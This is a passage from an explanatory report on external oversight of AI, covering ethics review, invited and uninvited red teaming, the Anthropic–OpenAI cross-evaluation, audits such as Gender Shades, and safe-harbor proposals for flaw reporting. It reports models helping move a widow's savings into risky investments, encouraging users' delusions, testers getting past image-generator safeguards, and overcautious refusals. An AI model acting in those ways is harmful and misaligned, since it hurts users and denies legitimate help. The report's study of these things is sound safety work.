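|---|---|---|---|
| University board (IRB) | Before researchers begin work with participants | A board that answers to federal rules | Permission to start or continue |
| Stanford's review | Before the grant is paid | Academics from the same university | A recommendation to release the money |
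| ICLR ethics flag | After most of the research is finished | Peer reviewers outside the project | Support for publication at one conference |
| Meta's approval of its chatbot rules | While the company was developing its chatbots | Its own staff | Internal approval of the rules |

Stanford's review comes at the best time for AI research, while the project is still a plan that the team can change quickly. It is less independent than it looks, because the panellists work at the same university as the people they review. The first round of comments is anonymous partly to protect relations between these colleagues. The panel of professors may spot a risk to school pupils, for example, but it includes no pupils, and Bernstein and colleagues call the absence of affected communities an obvious limitation.

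ICLR's reviewers have much less reason to protect the authors, but most of them have no expertise in ethics and see the project only once. Still, in 2021 NeurIPS accepted several papers only on condition that the authors dealt with ethical problems, and rejected one on ethical grounds. An author rejected by one conference can submit to another, just as a Stanford researcher can look for a different funder. Bernstein and colleagues cite that option in response to the charge that their review threatens academic freedom, but it also means that a refusal may only delay a harmful project.

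The Stanford panel never used its strongest sanction in the first year, although at least one member wanted to veto several projects. The threat of the sanction may have led researchers to improve their plans, or the panel may have accepted promises too easily. The case of the stress sensors suggests that both happened to some extent. Stanford planned to review projects again through the annual reports that grantees already write, which would let the panel check which promises the researchers had kept.

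Eleven of the 16 researchers interviewed agreed that the panel should be able to reject an especially problematic proposal, though five of them wanted it to work with the proposal's researchers first. Some engineers were more hesitant. One argued that research with worrying implications may be the most important to do, because somebody will build the technology anyway. Another feared that funders would start combining scientific merit and social good into a single score.

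A medical researcher asked what would happen to Stanford's panel if it approved a project that later did harm. The researcher thought an IRB would be in serious trouble but the panel would not, which made it unclear how much authority the panel should have. Company reviewers, by contrast, may be blamed for a product they tried to change, while the executives who overruled them can still launch the next one.

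## Red teaming by invited outsiders

Red teamers use a system, while ethics reviewers mostly read about it in a proposal, a paper or a set of rules. When red teamers get the system to behave harmfully, they have a record of what it did, which a developer will find harder to dismiss than a reviewer's worry. Companies invite outsiders partly to find problems their own staff would miss, but the outsiders' ability to find them depends a good deal on decisions the company makes before they start.

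### From the invitation to the release

OpenAI has invited outside red teamers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure from inside the company.

OpenAI begins red teaming with a list of risks, and for each one tries to specify what could go wrong, who would suffer and who or what would cause it. Internal teams generally set the first priorities, because they have seen the early test results and know what the model will probably be able to do. The outsiders can then add to the list or sharpen it. This is a sensible way to start, but it means the staff's views shape the work before outsiders join. The company won't look for testers who know about a danger that none of its staff has thought of.

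The list then guides the choice of testers. For the language model GPT-4, OpenAI prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the danger of a model seeking power. For DALL-E 3, it was more concerned with misleading images and biased depictions of people. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) acknowledges that the selection of testers introduced biases and probably influenced how the testers interpreted risks and probed the model's politics and values.

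OpenAI also decides which version of the model the testers will use. An early version without safeguards can reveal the worst the model can do, but some of its faults will be gone by launch. A nearly finished version is closer to what users will get, though it may lack the monitoring and enforcement of the final product. As in Collingridge's dilemma, but on a scale of weeks, only the released product fully matches what users experience, and by then they are already using it.

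For an exploratory exercise, testers often get open-ended instructions and can try whatever they like. For a more structured one, OpenAI may specify which dangers to look for and how to report them. A tester told to check whether a chatbot will help with violence might not think to mention that it was flattering. The interface also matters, because people explore more freely in something that looks like ChatGPT than in a form for labelling data.

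Testers usually record each finding in a set format: what they typed, how the model responded, the type of harm, how serious it was and why they thought so. This format suits a harm that fits into one exchange much better than a slow change over a long conversation. Ahmad and colleagues expect it to need changing as conversations grow longer and models do more.

Staff then compare the findings with company policy. If no policy applies, they decide whether to write one or change how the model should behave. The company can therefore address a harm it did not expect, provided that staff agree it is a harm. While testing GPT-4o, for instance, red teamers found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice when it answered. OpenAI built safeguards against this and a test to detect it.

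Much of the lasting value of red teaming comes from turning its findings into repeatable tests. DALL-E 3's testers found gaps in its safeguards against misleading images, sexual images and images of self-harm. OpenAI had GPT-4 write many more requests like theirs, then used another program to check that the system refused each request or made it safe. A company can run such a test again on every later model. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra in 2026, it still drew on human red teaming, along with difficult requests from real use, and it rechecked weaknesses that people had found in earlier testing periods. But tests built from red teaming findings miss any subject that no tester raised.

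Ahmad and colleagues set out a procedure that ends with these tests and gives the testers no say in the release. They write that red teaming needs to be combined with thresholds set by outsiders and with accountability for the risks it uncovers. For GPT-4o, however, OpenAI set the threshold itself.

The testers can't freely publish what they saw, either. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that surveys AI companies about safety, that results from the red teaming period are confidential or require its approval. OpenAI also makes the final decision about what appears in its system cards. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes similar terms for the organisations that assess OpenAI's unreleased models. OpenAI says it reviews their publications for confidentiality and accuracy, offers to pay all of them and never makes payment depend on the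 result. But early access is valuable to researchers and businesses, and testers who hope to be invited again may hesitate to publish findings that embarrass the company. People who test a released product without an invitation don't need the company's approval to publish.

### Which testers can find a fault

Suppose that each tester has a chance p of finding a particular fault. The chance that one tester misses it is 1 − p, and if n testers work independently, the chance that all of them miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one finds it is therefore:

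1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In an invented example, a chatbot gives the wrong dose of a common medicine, but only when asked in Welsh. Each Welsh-speaking tester has a one-in-ten chance of finding the mistake, and other testers have no chance.

| Welsh speakers among 50 testers | Chance that anyone finds the fault |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 88% |
| 50 | More than 99% |

Testers who speak no Welsh will not find a model's faults in Welsh, however many testers the company invites. They may well find plenty of other faults, so the company could easily believe that the exercise had been thorough.

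The first Welsh speaker raises the chance of finding the fault by ten percentage points and the twentieth by only about one. This favours inviting a few people from many groups. Suppose the chatbot has a similar dangerous fault in each of ten languages. Fifty speakers of one language will almost certainly find that language's fault and miss the other nine. Five speakers of each language will find about four of the ten on average, but the company would still release the chatbot with about six.

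The formula assumes that testers miss things independently, so it doesn't hold when their errors are correlated. If there is a 50% chance that the company's instructions will steer everyone away from medical questions, twenty Welsh speakers have only a 44% chance of finding the fault, and adding more speakers can't raise that above 50%.

Testers also have to recognise the fault when they see it. If only half of the Welsh speakers would know that the dose was wrong, each one's chance of reporting it drops from 10% to 5%. The chance that at least one of twenty reports it then falls from 88% to 64%. Adding a Welsh-speaking pharmacist would improve the chance of detection more than adding another Welsh speaker with no medical training.

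### Testing for bias in nine countries

The *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes an exercise organised by the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singapore government agency. IMDA invited 54 experts from nine Asian countries, in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies. In November 2024 they tested four language models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1, without being told which was which. They asked questions as ordinary users would, without technical tricks, because IMDA wanted to know how often bias appears in everyday use.

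Before the exercise, the experts influenced what it would look for by meeting online to discuss prejudices in their own countries and vote on which mattered most. The organisers had started from nine categories of bias in a benchmark designed for English speakers in the United States. Caste, which the Indian experts ranked first, is not one of the nine. Vietnamese experts pointed out that age bias in Vietnam tends to work against the young, because people regard their elders as wiser.

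In a half-day of testing, the experts flagged 2,209 responses as biased, and trained annotators agreed with them on 1,335, about 25 per expert. Another 308 people from seven countries took part online in December, and annotators accepted 1,887 of their 3,104 reports. Many of the biased answers at the November event were flattering on the surface. For example, models named the South Korean province with the prettiest people.

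About 69% of the November cases were in regional languages and 31% in English. IMDA takes this as a sign of weaker safeguards outside English, but notes that the testers' command of each language affected the figures. The difference may also reflect who judged the responses, since staff affiliated with IMDA scored the English ones and each country had its own annotator for the regional language. If the English scorers were stricter about what counted as a case, that alone could produce a gap. A fairer comparison would use the same questions in both languages and have the same bilingual people judge the answers.

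The scoring rules help explain why 86% of the cases took a single prompt. Testers earned three points for a case that took one prompt, two for two prompts and one for three. The organisers discouraged longer conversations because single questions are easier to turn into a benchmark, but this gave testers little reason to look for bias that emerges slowly over a conversation.

The exercise establishes that people with local knowledge can find a great deal of bias quickly. Nobody gave the same task to people unfamiliar with the nine countries, so we don't know how much of that bias other testers would have missed. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes a 2026 follow-up on a different problem, data leaks by AI applications, which had more than 80 participants from 14 countries.

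### Finding a harm and recognising it

*STAR*, a Google DeepMind study (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), compared red teaming by members of a demographic group with red teaming by other people. In the study, 225 testers held 8,360 conversations with a chatbot. Software randomly assembled each tester's instructions, including which rule to try to make the chatbot break. If the rule was against hate speech or discriminatory stereotypes, the instructions also named a target group, such as Black women or Asian people. Members of the target group made half of these attempts, and other people made the rest.

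Two raters then judged whether the chatbot had broken the rule. They usually belonged to the target group, but the researchers also collected ratings from people who did not.

| | Members of the target group | Other people |
|---|---|---|
| Testers' attempts that broke the assigned rule | 26% | 29% |
| Testers' attempts that broke any rule | 41% | 35% |
| Conversations raters judged to break the hate speech rule | 50% | 41% |
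| Conversations raters judged to break the stereotypes rule | 44% | 41% |

When the researchers looked at each rule separately, only the difference in judging hate speech was statistically significant. For both rules together, members of the target group judged that the chatbot had broken the rule in 45% of cases. The size of the overall gap is unclear, because the paper reports 30% for other raters in its text but 38% or 39% in its tables. The lower table figures also look odd, since a combined rate should not be below the rates for both of the rules it combines.

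Who does the testing may still matter, even when the right people judge the results. The study's instructions named the group to test for, so a white man testing for stereotypes about Black women did not have to think of the idea himself. In an open-ended exercise he might never have tried it. All the participants lived in the United States and worked in English, so the study did not cover faults that appear only in another language.

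In their written reasons, members of the target group objected more often to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes, which also came up often in Singapore, while other raters objected more often when a user said something prejudiced and the chatbot did not challenge it. A company that relied on only one group could therefore miss some of these problems. Weidinger and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people's race, gender and region influenced what they considered offensive.

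The raters often disagreed. On a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, they scored about 0.5. Some had interpreted the instructions differently, for example by excusing stereotypes in a fictional story. When two raters disagreed strongly, a third read both explanations before giving a judgement, and the researchers kept all three judgements. This is slower than taking a majority vote, but a vote would have overridden the views of a small group whenever most raters came from outside that group.

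Weidinger and colleagues argue that the people a remark targets have the best claim to judge whether it is hateful. That is persuasive for offence but less so for questions of fact. The researchers did assign medical conversations to medical professionals and public affairs to fact-checkers. Having people judge remarks about their own group also means asking them to read abuse of it for hours. Ahmad and colleagues warn that red teaming can cause psychological harm, especially to testers from marginalised groups. The STAR researchers built in breaks, let people opt out and paid by the hour so that nobody had a reason to rush.

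### When the outsiders are another AI company

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. The testers were outsiders in that they didn't work for the company whose models they were testing, and they had expertise, computing power and test software that few other outsiders could match. But they had all chosen to work at a company building very powerful AI.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's side of the exercise. An AI system played the user in about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns with each model, plus 250 of 80 turns. Another AI scored the results, and the researchers read a selection. They looked mainly for willingness to help with misuse, excessive agreement with users, attempts at self-preservation and ability to evade oversight.

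GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with harmful requests more readily than the researchers had expected. In one simulation, GPT-4.1 helped a financial adviser move a 68-year-old widow's savings into risky, high-fee investments, although she had said that volatility worried her. OpenAI's o3 matched or outperformed Anthropic's own models on most tests.

Models from both companies sometimes encouraged users' apparent delusions, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 did so especially often. The models usually began by questioning the belief and suggesting that the user seek help, but became encouraging after a few turns if the user ignored the suggestion. A test with one question per conversation would have shown only the good advice at the start.

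OpenAI (2025) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models followed the right instructions, resisted attempts to bypass their safeguards, made false statements, or schemed by covertly pursuing their own goals. In the tests for false statements, the models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions. This made them less likely to mislead people but also less useful.

OpenAI said the weaknesses Anthropic identified generally matched its own research priorities. This could mean that both companies had correctly identified the most important problems or that they shared the same blind spots, and their agreement alone doesn't show which. Neither company's list included effects on friendships, schools or jobs, but the exercise was about how models behave, and neither company had promised to cover their wider effects.

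The companies surprised each other a little. Anthropic tested for some behaviour that OpenAI had not prioritised, such as models reporting wrongdoing to the press or drifting into spiritual language in long conversations. Bowman and colleagues say that no single team can explore every useful test, which is a good reason to bring in a second team, even one that thinks much like the first.

A developer's familiarity with its own models also makes it harder to compare them fairly with another company's. GPT-4o and o3 made errors using tools in about 6% of conversations, probably because Anthropic had built some of its software for Claude. Some of OpenAI's tests came from red teamers who had searched for weaknesses in OpenAI's models, so Claude's good results on them were unsurprising. Both companies warned against precise comparisons.

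The models were already public, so the results came too late to affect their release. Each company showed the other its results to avoid major misunderstandings, then published its own report. Few invited testers can publish in such detail about a company's models. The arrangement may have worked because each company had the same leverage over the other.

### Is it for show?

A 2023 US presidential order on AI mentioned red teaming eight times and defined it as a structured effort to find flaws. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, objected that the definition left out almost everything someone would need to know to run an exercise, such as which flaws to look for, who should take part and what should happen afterwards. They examined 104 research papers and six exercises, five run by AI companies and one at the DEF CON hacker conference. They concluded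 that presenting red teaming as an answer to every risk came close to "security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without making them much safer.

The exercises varied. Some companies chose experts and gave them months, while others hired members of the public online for 30 to 50 minutes a task. Later exercises have varied just as much, and *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) classifies some as having fewer than 100 testers and others as having at least 1,000. An outsider therefore learns very little if a company says only that it has red-teamed a model.

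Feffer and colleagues also found that testers who were short of time kept returning to harms that were easy to produce and did not explore difficult ones. Only three of the six exercises led to public examples of what had gone wrong. Companies gave so few details of their remedies that it was often hard to tell whether they had fixed the problems. Testers found harmful behaviour in all six exercises, but no company withheld its model as a result.

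That last finding needs careful interpretation, because Feffer and colleagues found their cases through public reports and news stories. If red teaming had persuaded a company to cancel a model in secret, they would probably have found no report of it. A company can also fix a fault and then release the product, as OpenAI did when testers of DALL-E 2 got past its safeguards against sexual images. The better question is whether the remedy worked, and the companies' silence about this is a serious problem.

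Companies could have good reasons for some of that silence, since publishing a way around a safeguard may help people who want to misuse the model. But Feffer and colleagues point out that companies could safely reveal much more than they do, including the cost of an exercise and which risks the testers did not examine. They propose questions for organisers to answer before, during and after an exercise, including what level of risk is acceptable and who is responsible for fixing what the testers find. A company that answered those two questions in advance would find it harder to explain away an unwelcome result.

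Another of their criticisms, that red teaming gives too much attention to harms whose definition people dispute, is less convincing for social impacts. Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with disputed harms, such as hate speech, and 19 dealt only with harms that nearly everyone agrees are unacceptable, such as leaking private data. Feffer and colleagues cite evidence that this focus can make models overcautious, including one that refused to explain how to buy a can of Coke. But many social impacts are disputed, and the raters in the STAR study disagreed partly because they had different experiences. Testers who kept to undisputed harms would leave out much of what the experts in Singapore found.

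Defenders of red teaming mostly make modest claims for it. Chris Meserole, director of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in *How Red Teaming Goes Wrong in AI* (Bajema, 2024) that it "can be a great starting point" but is far from a panacea. Ahmad and colleagues say much the same. Feffer and colleagues themselves report that in all six cases red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods had apparently missed. The dispute is mainly about how much reassurance to take from red teaming, rather than whether to do it.

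In a more ambitious reply, Weidinger and colleagues argue that organisers can make red teaming less vague by specifying what each tester should try. They compared the conversations from their own exercise with those from two others that gave testers much more freedom. Testers in Anthropic's exercise concentrated on malicious requests and sexually explicit stories, while those at DEF CON often tried to obtain passwords and personal data. Freedom did not lead to broader coverage, perhaps because people left to themselves try whatever is familiar or easy. However, the comparison is loose because the exercises involved different models and rules.

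Even with better instructions, red-teaming results don't measure safety. *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory* (Chouldechova, 2024) argues that people generally shouldn't compare success rates across times, settings or systems. If a company advertises that testers broke its model's rules in 20% of attempts, compared with 40% for another model, its model may be safer. But the company may also have chosen less skilled testers, or its testers may have had a harder task.

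### Short sessions and slow effects

Weidinger and colleagues also included conversations that real users had flagged because a model had done something they didn't want. The researchers counted about 30% of these as being about advice and recommendations, compared with less than 1% in the three red teaming exercises. Some users may simply have disliked an answer, so this does not prove that red teamers missed a third of all harms. But it suggests that people trying to make a chatbot misbehave rarely ask it for advice, although ordinary users rely on it for that. Bad advice about whether to leave a job or a husband can do harm without breaking any rule.

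Testers often have little time, too. The STAR testers averaged about 12 minutes per conversation. Experts can have much longer. OpenAI began recruiting GPT-4's testers in August 2022, about seven months before launch. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute asked companies about the longest continuous access they had given any outside evaluator before a release. OpenAI chose "more than two weeks" for its model o3, and the Chinese company Zhipu AI chose "more than three weeks". xAI had not commissioned any outside testing of its model. These figures show that an outsider may get little time unless the company lets evaluators work inside it for months. They do not establish that testing has become shorter, because a whole campaign can last longer than one evaluator's access.

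Extra weeks would help red teamers find complicated faults, but wouldn't help much with an effect like attachment. Suppose each of 100 red teamers had a 0.15% chance of becoming attached, in line with OpenAI's estimate for weekly ChatGPT users. By the coverage formula, the chance that at least one of them would become attached is only about 14%. The real chance would probably be lower, because they were there for a few months at most and knew they were doing a job.

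Companies can partly solve this problem by having an AI play the user, as Anthropic did. This lets them run thousands of long conversations and simulate lonely or confused people, who may be rare among testers. Such tests can show that a chatbot encourages dependence, but not how many people will become dependent or what will happen to their marriages, because simulated users have no relationships outside the conversation.

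Ahmad and colleagues raise the related difficulty that a test describes a model at one moment, while companies keep changing their products after release. A chatbot that was suitably distant in testing may become warmer after an update. Users also change as they learn to trust it or start using it in ways nobody had in mind when the company wrote its instructions.

Some effects also appear only when many people use a system. A red teamer can discover that a chatbot will write a passable school essay, but not what happens to a school when most of its pupils hand one in. Each essay might be harmless and break no rule. To learn the effect on the school, researchers would have to study it before and after pupils started using the chatbot, including pupils who never used it.

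## Audits and flaw reports by uninvited outsiders

Anyone who can buy access to an AI product can test it without asking its developer. They can choose a question that the developer overlooked or would rather avoid, and name the developer when they publish the answer. But they see only what customers see, not the training data or the developer's own test results, and they start only after people are already using the product.

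### An audit of face analysis

In spring 2017, Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii offered software that classified people in photographs as male or female. None published accuracy figures on the standard tests. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, measured the software's accuracy themselves.

In two existing test collections of photographs, about 80% and 86% of the people had lighter skin, so a program could do badly on darker skin and still score well overall. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. These parliaments had many women and, between them, a wide range of skin colours. A dermatologist placed each face on a six-point scale of skin type, which the researchers divided into "lighter" and "darker".

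The three programs classified between 88% and 94% of the faces correctly, but Microsoft's misclassified 20.8% of the darker-skinned women and none of the lighter-skinned men. IBM's misclassified 34.7% of the darker-skinned women. Grouping the results by gender or skin type alone would have understated the problem, since IBM's error rate was about 20% for all women and 22% for all darker-skinned people.

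The African portraits tended to be of lower quality than the European ones, which could have explained the gap. So Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa, whose portraits were consistent and whose parliament included both lighter- and darker-skinned members. Microsoft's program made no mistakes there on men or lighter-skinned women but misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women, so photo quality could not fully explain the gap. The researchers suspected that the training data had too few faces like these, but as outsiders they could not check.

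Gebru worked at Microsoft Research, so the audit was not strictly external to Microsoft. It was external to IBM and Megvii.

### Testing the companies again

The researchers sent their paper to the three companies on 19 December 2017, with the companies' names removed. The New York Times reported the findings and named the companies on 9 February 2018. IBM released a new version of its software 66 days after the researchers sent the paper, Microsoft after 189 days, and Megvii after 190 days.

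Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018. They also tested programs from Amazon and a smaller company, Kairos, neither of which the first audit had covered. The table gives the share of faces that each program misclassified.

| Company | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | Lighter-skinned men, 2017 | Lighter-skinned men, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
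| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Megvii | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% | Not tested | 0.0% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% | Not tested | 0.0% |

The test included about 270 darker-skinned women, so Microsoft's program went from roughly 56 mistakes on this group to four. The audit very probably influenced what the three named companies did. All three improved most on the group it had highlighted, and IBM and Microsoft referred to it when they announced their updates.

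The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence, because nobody had tested them in 2017. They might have been improving too, from a worse starting point. That is hard to believe for Amazon, though. IBM's error rate for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 percentage points, the smallest drop among the three companies tested that year. If Amazon's had fallen by as much, it would have started at about 49%, barely better than random guessing.

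Even so, the audit's publicity may not fully explain the difference between the two groups. Raji and Buolamwini chose Amazon because police were using its face recognition, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first audit. The companies also differed in size and in their plans for the technology. The comparison also can't separate the effects of private notice, press coverage and competition between the named companies. IBM's update came only two weeks after the New York Times article, so IBM probably began work on it before the publicity, although it had reason to expect publicity.

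Companies might also have improved on this test without improving as much elsewhere. The researchers had not given them the photographs, but the paper explained how to assemble a similar set. IBM did so and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, counting only the answers its program gave with more than 99% confidence. The second audit found an error rate of 17.0%.

Face recognition still made more errors for some racial groups after gender classification improved. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested how well 189 programs, most of the industry's, could tell whether two photographs showed the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white faces, depending on the program. As a remedy, IBM built a more varied collection of faces, but it used Flickr photographs whose subjects had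 not agreed to this use.

A more accurate face recognition program can still do harm if police use it to watch people. Civil rights groups and legislators cited the audit in campaigns against police use of the technology. In June 2020 IBM left the face recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its software for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to police until a federal law regulated it. These decisions followed mass protests for racial equality, so it is hard to tell how much the audit contributed.

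### Permission to test

Auditors who test chatbots may break the developer's terms of service. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, reviewed the policies of seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. The terms prohibited much of what testers need to do, such as getting past safeguards or prompting a model to produce hate speech. These bans are meant to stop malicious users, but they also apply to researchers.

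A researcher who breaks the terms of service can lose an account they need for other work. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether the generator copied existing images. The artist lost hundreds of dollars in fees.

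Researchers also fear lawsuits. Companies can sue under a US law against unauthorised access to computers, or under a copyright law against bypassing technical protections. When The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's tests of its models amounted to hacking.

Longpre and colleagues describe researchers who investigated milder problems than they otherwise would have, or told only close contacts what they had found. This account comes from informal discussions among people who went ahead with such research, so it leaves out anyone the rules deterred completely and cannot show how common such deterrence is.

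Under one proposal, companies would make two promises. The first, a legal safe harbour, is not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow published rules. The second, a technical safe harbour, is to make reasonable efforts not to penalise those researchers' accounts, and to offer an appeal if they are penalised. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, avoid harming users and keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

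In 2024 Meta and Anthropic reserved the right to decide whether research was done in good faith, which gave researchers little protection against a company that disliked their results. Longpre and colleagues want researchers to be able to justify their conduct to someone other than the company, such as a court.

OpenAI adopted part of the proposal after seeing an early draft, extending its protection for security research to academic research on model safety, although the exact scope remained unclear. In its rules on Bugcrowd, a platform for reporting flaws, OpenAI promised legal protection for research on model behaviour that followed its policy. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief by some of the same researchers, still concluded that none of the seven companies offered comprehensive protection. By then, more than 350 researchers and advocates had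 signed an open letter asking for it.

In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, published a standard set of protections for good-faith AI research. A company that adopts them promises not to take legal action against good-faith researchers, and to support them if someone else does. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* named no AI developer that had signed up at the launch. It described Anthropic's own policy, which asks researchers to coordinate the timing of publication with the company but supports their right to publish.

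### From discovery to fix

Outsiders also need somewhere to send what they find. WIRED describes a case that went well. Researchers noticed that OpenAI's GPT-3.5, when told to repeat certain words a thousand times, began producing fragments of personal information from its training data, including phone numbers and email addresses. They worked with OpenAI to fix the flaw before publishing.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Shayne Longpre and 33 others, proposed making flaw reporting by outsiders routine. According to Nadine Farid Johnson of the Knight Institute, a free speech organisation, they found that many researchers either did not report flaws or told only one developer, although the flaws also affected other companies' models. The paper proposes legal protection, a standard way to report flaws, and shared infrastructure to pass the reports on.

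Suppose a company releases the chatbot that sometimes gets a medicine's dose wrong in Welsh, and a pharmacist notices. The pharmacist's report could stall at any of these steps:

1. **Testing.** The pharmacist asks the same question 100 times and gets 12 wrong answers. Someone who fears losing their account might stop after two or three.
2. **Reporting.** The pharmacist has to find the right channel. OpenAI, for example, excludes false answers from its policy on security flaws and directs people to separate channels for safety problems.
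3. **Reproducing.** An employee tries the question five times. With an error rate of 12%, there is a 53% chance that all five answers will be correct and the employee will see no problem. A report that gives the exact wording, the model version and the number of attempts makes this mistake less likely.
4. **Judging.** The company needs someone who knows both Welsh and medicine to assess the danger. Otherwise, staff may treat the report as one more factual error.
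5. **Fixing.** The company could make the chatbot refuse all questions about doses in Welsh. This would be quick, but it would deny Welsh speakers help that English speakers still get. Correcting the answers would take longer.
6. **Checking.** The pharmacist repeats the test. Even 100 correct answers would be compatible with a remaining error rate of up to about 3%.
7. **Sharing.** Other chatbots may make the same mistake. Without a shared system, the pharmacist has to start again with each company.
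8. **Publishing.** An agreed date gives the company a deadline. Without one, it can leave the report unanswered while people continue to ask about the medicine.

Companies can encourage reports by paying for them. OpenAI's programme for security flaws had paid rewards for 409 flaws since April 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine. In March 2026, OpenAI added a second programme for safety problems that are not security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). Its top reward is $7,500, for serious problems that a researcher can reproduce consistently, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

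The safety programme mostly covers AI agents that do something harmful, leaks of OpenAI's confidential information, and ways around account controls. Getting past a model's safeguards does not qualify on its own, though OpenAI sometimes invites researchers to private programmes on particular dangers, such as biological weapons. Other flaws may qualify if they lead directly to user harm and have a specific remedy. The pharmacist's report might qualify on those grounds.

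A report that a chatbot makes some people see less of their friends probably would not qualify for a reward under a programme that pays for flaw reports. Each conversation may be faultless on its own, and there may be no specific fix to suggest. Outsiders would also struggle to gather evidence, because they can see many social media posts but not other people's conversations with a chatbot. They can survey users, but reward programmes are not designed for survey results.

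### The case for limits

Companies have good reasons to control testing. Someone trying to misuse a model may send much the same requests as a researcher. Companies also watch for mass collection of their models' answers. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies share information to detect competitors who do this in breach of their terms. An auditor who sends thousands of automated questions could look suspicious for the same reason. (The arrangement also shows that rival developers can share information quickly when they want to, which a common system for flaw reports would require.)

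Longpre and colleagues reply that their protections would depend on what a person did, not on whether they called themselves a researcher. Anyone who misused a model or ignored the rules would lose the protection. This is convincing for lawsuits, because a court can examine the evidence afterwards, but less so for account suspensions, because the company has to decide whether to block someone while the requests are arriving. An appeal could restore a researcher's account, but perhaps only after weeks of lost work.

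A test like the one on GPT-3.5 can also expose real people's personal details. The proposed rules would require a researcher who came across such data to stop testing, report it at once and delete every copy. But a company's promise could not protect researchers from criminal charges. In some places it is illegal to make an image generator produce certain images, even as a test. Longpre and colleagues want governments to give clear guidance, and protection where appropriate, for that kind of testing.

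Weak reports take up staff time that could go to serious ones. OpenAI excludes reports that a model was merely rude or gave information that is easy to find with a search engine. An attack in which someone else's text takes control of a user's AI agent must work at least half the time to qualify. This rule filters out flukes, but it also excludes some dangerous flaws. An attack that worked one time in five would not qualify, yet someone who tried it on 1,000 people would succeed with about 200 of them.

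To reduce the burden on companies, Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or nonprofits approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan has already acted as an intermediary for research on Meta's social media data. The arrangement would be less useful if companies could choose to work only with intermediaries that rarely criticise them.

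## External advisory boards

An advisory board can hear about a product while it is still an idea, whereas an outside auditor usually has to wait until people are using it. But the company normally chooses the board's members, decides what to show them and can ignore their advice.

### How a board works

A company planning a chatbot companion for widowed people might set up a board to advise on it. The company would probably invite experts who are willing to work with it, and would be unlikely to invite anyone who thinks the product should not exist. It may also pay board members. Fees let people without a university salary take part, but a member who relies on the fee may hesitate to offend the company.

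The company then decides what the board sees and when. Members who hear about the companion a year before launch can argue against building it, but if they hear two weeks before, they can do little more than suggest a warning label. They also need the company's own data, such as how long bereaved testers talked to the companion each night, because otherwise they can comment only on what the company chooses to present.

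Executives can ignore the board's advice without consequence if they are the only ones who read it. If the board publishes it, journalists and the company's own staff can ask why the company didn't follow it, and the company will find it harder to stay silent if it has promised to respond publicly. Members whom the company ignores can complain privately, speak publicly if their contracts allow it, or resign.

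A board can affect a company in three ways. It can provide new information, such as what bereavement counsellors know about people who keep talking to the dead. It can put pressure on the company by making it more embarrassing to go ahead with a decision. And it can lend the company its reputation, even if the company ignores its advice, because people may trust an AI companion more if they hear that respected psychologists advised on it.

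### Google's nine-day council

In late March 2019, Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. Its eight members were to meet four times that year to discuss subjects such as face recognition. One member was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove her, objecting to her views on transgender people and immigrants. Another member, a privacy researcher, withdrew. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it and before it had met.

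There was a case for including a conservative, since conservatives also use Google and a council without any might have shared the political assumptions of Google's staff. But the petitioners distinguished between a member who doubts a product and one who opposes the rights of people the product may harm. Because Google had picked the members itself, it had to defend each choice, and it abandoned the council.

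The council never gave any advice, so nobody knows whether Google would have followed it.

### Axon and its ethics board

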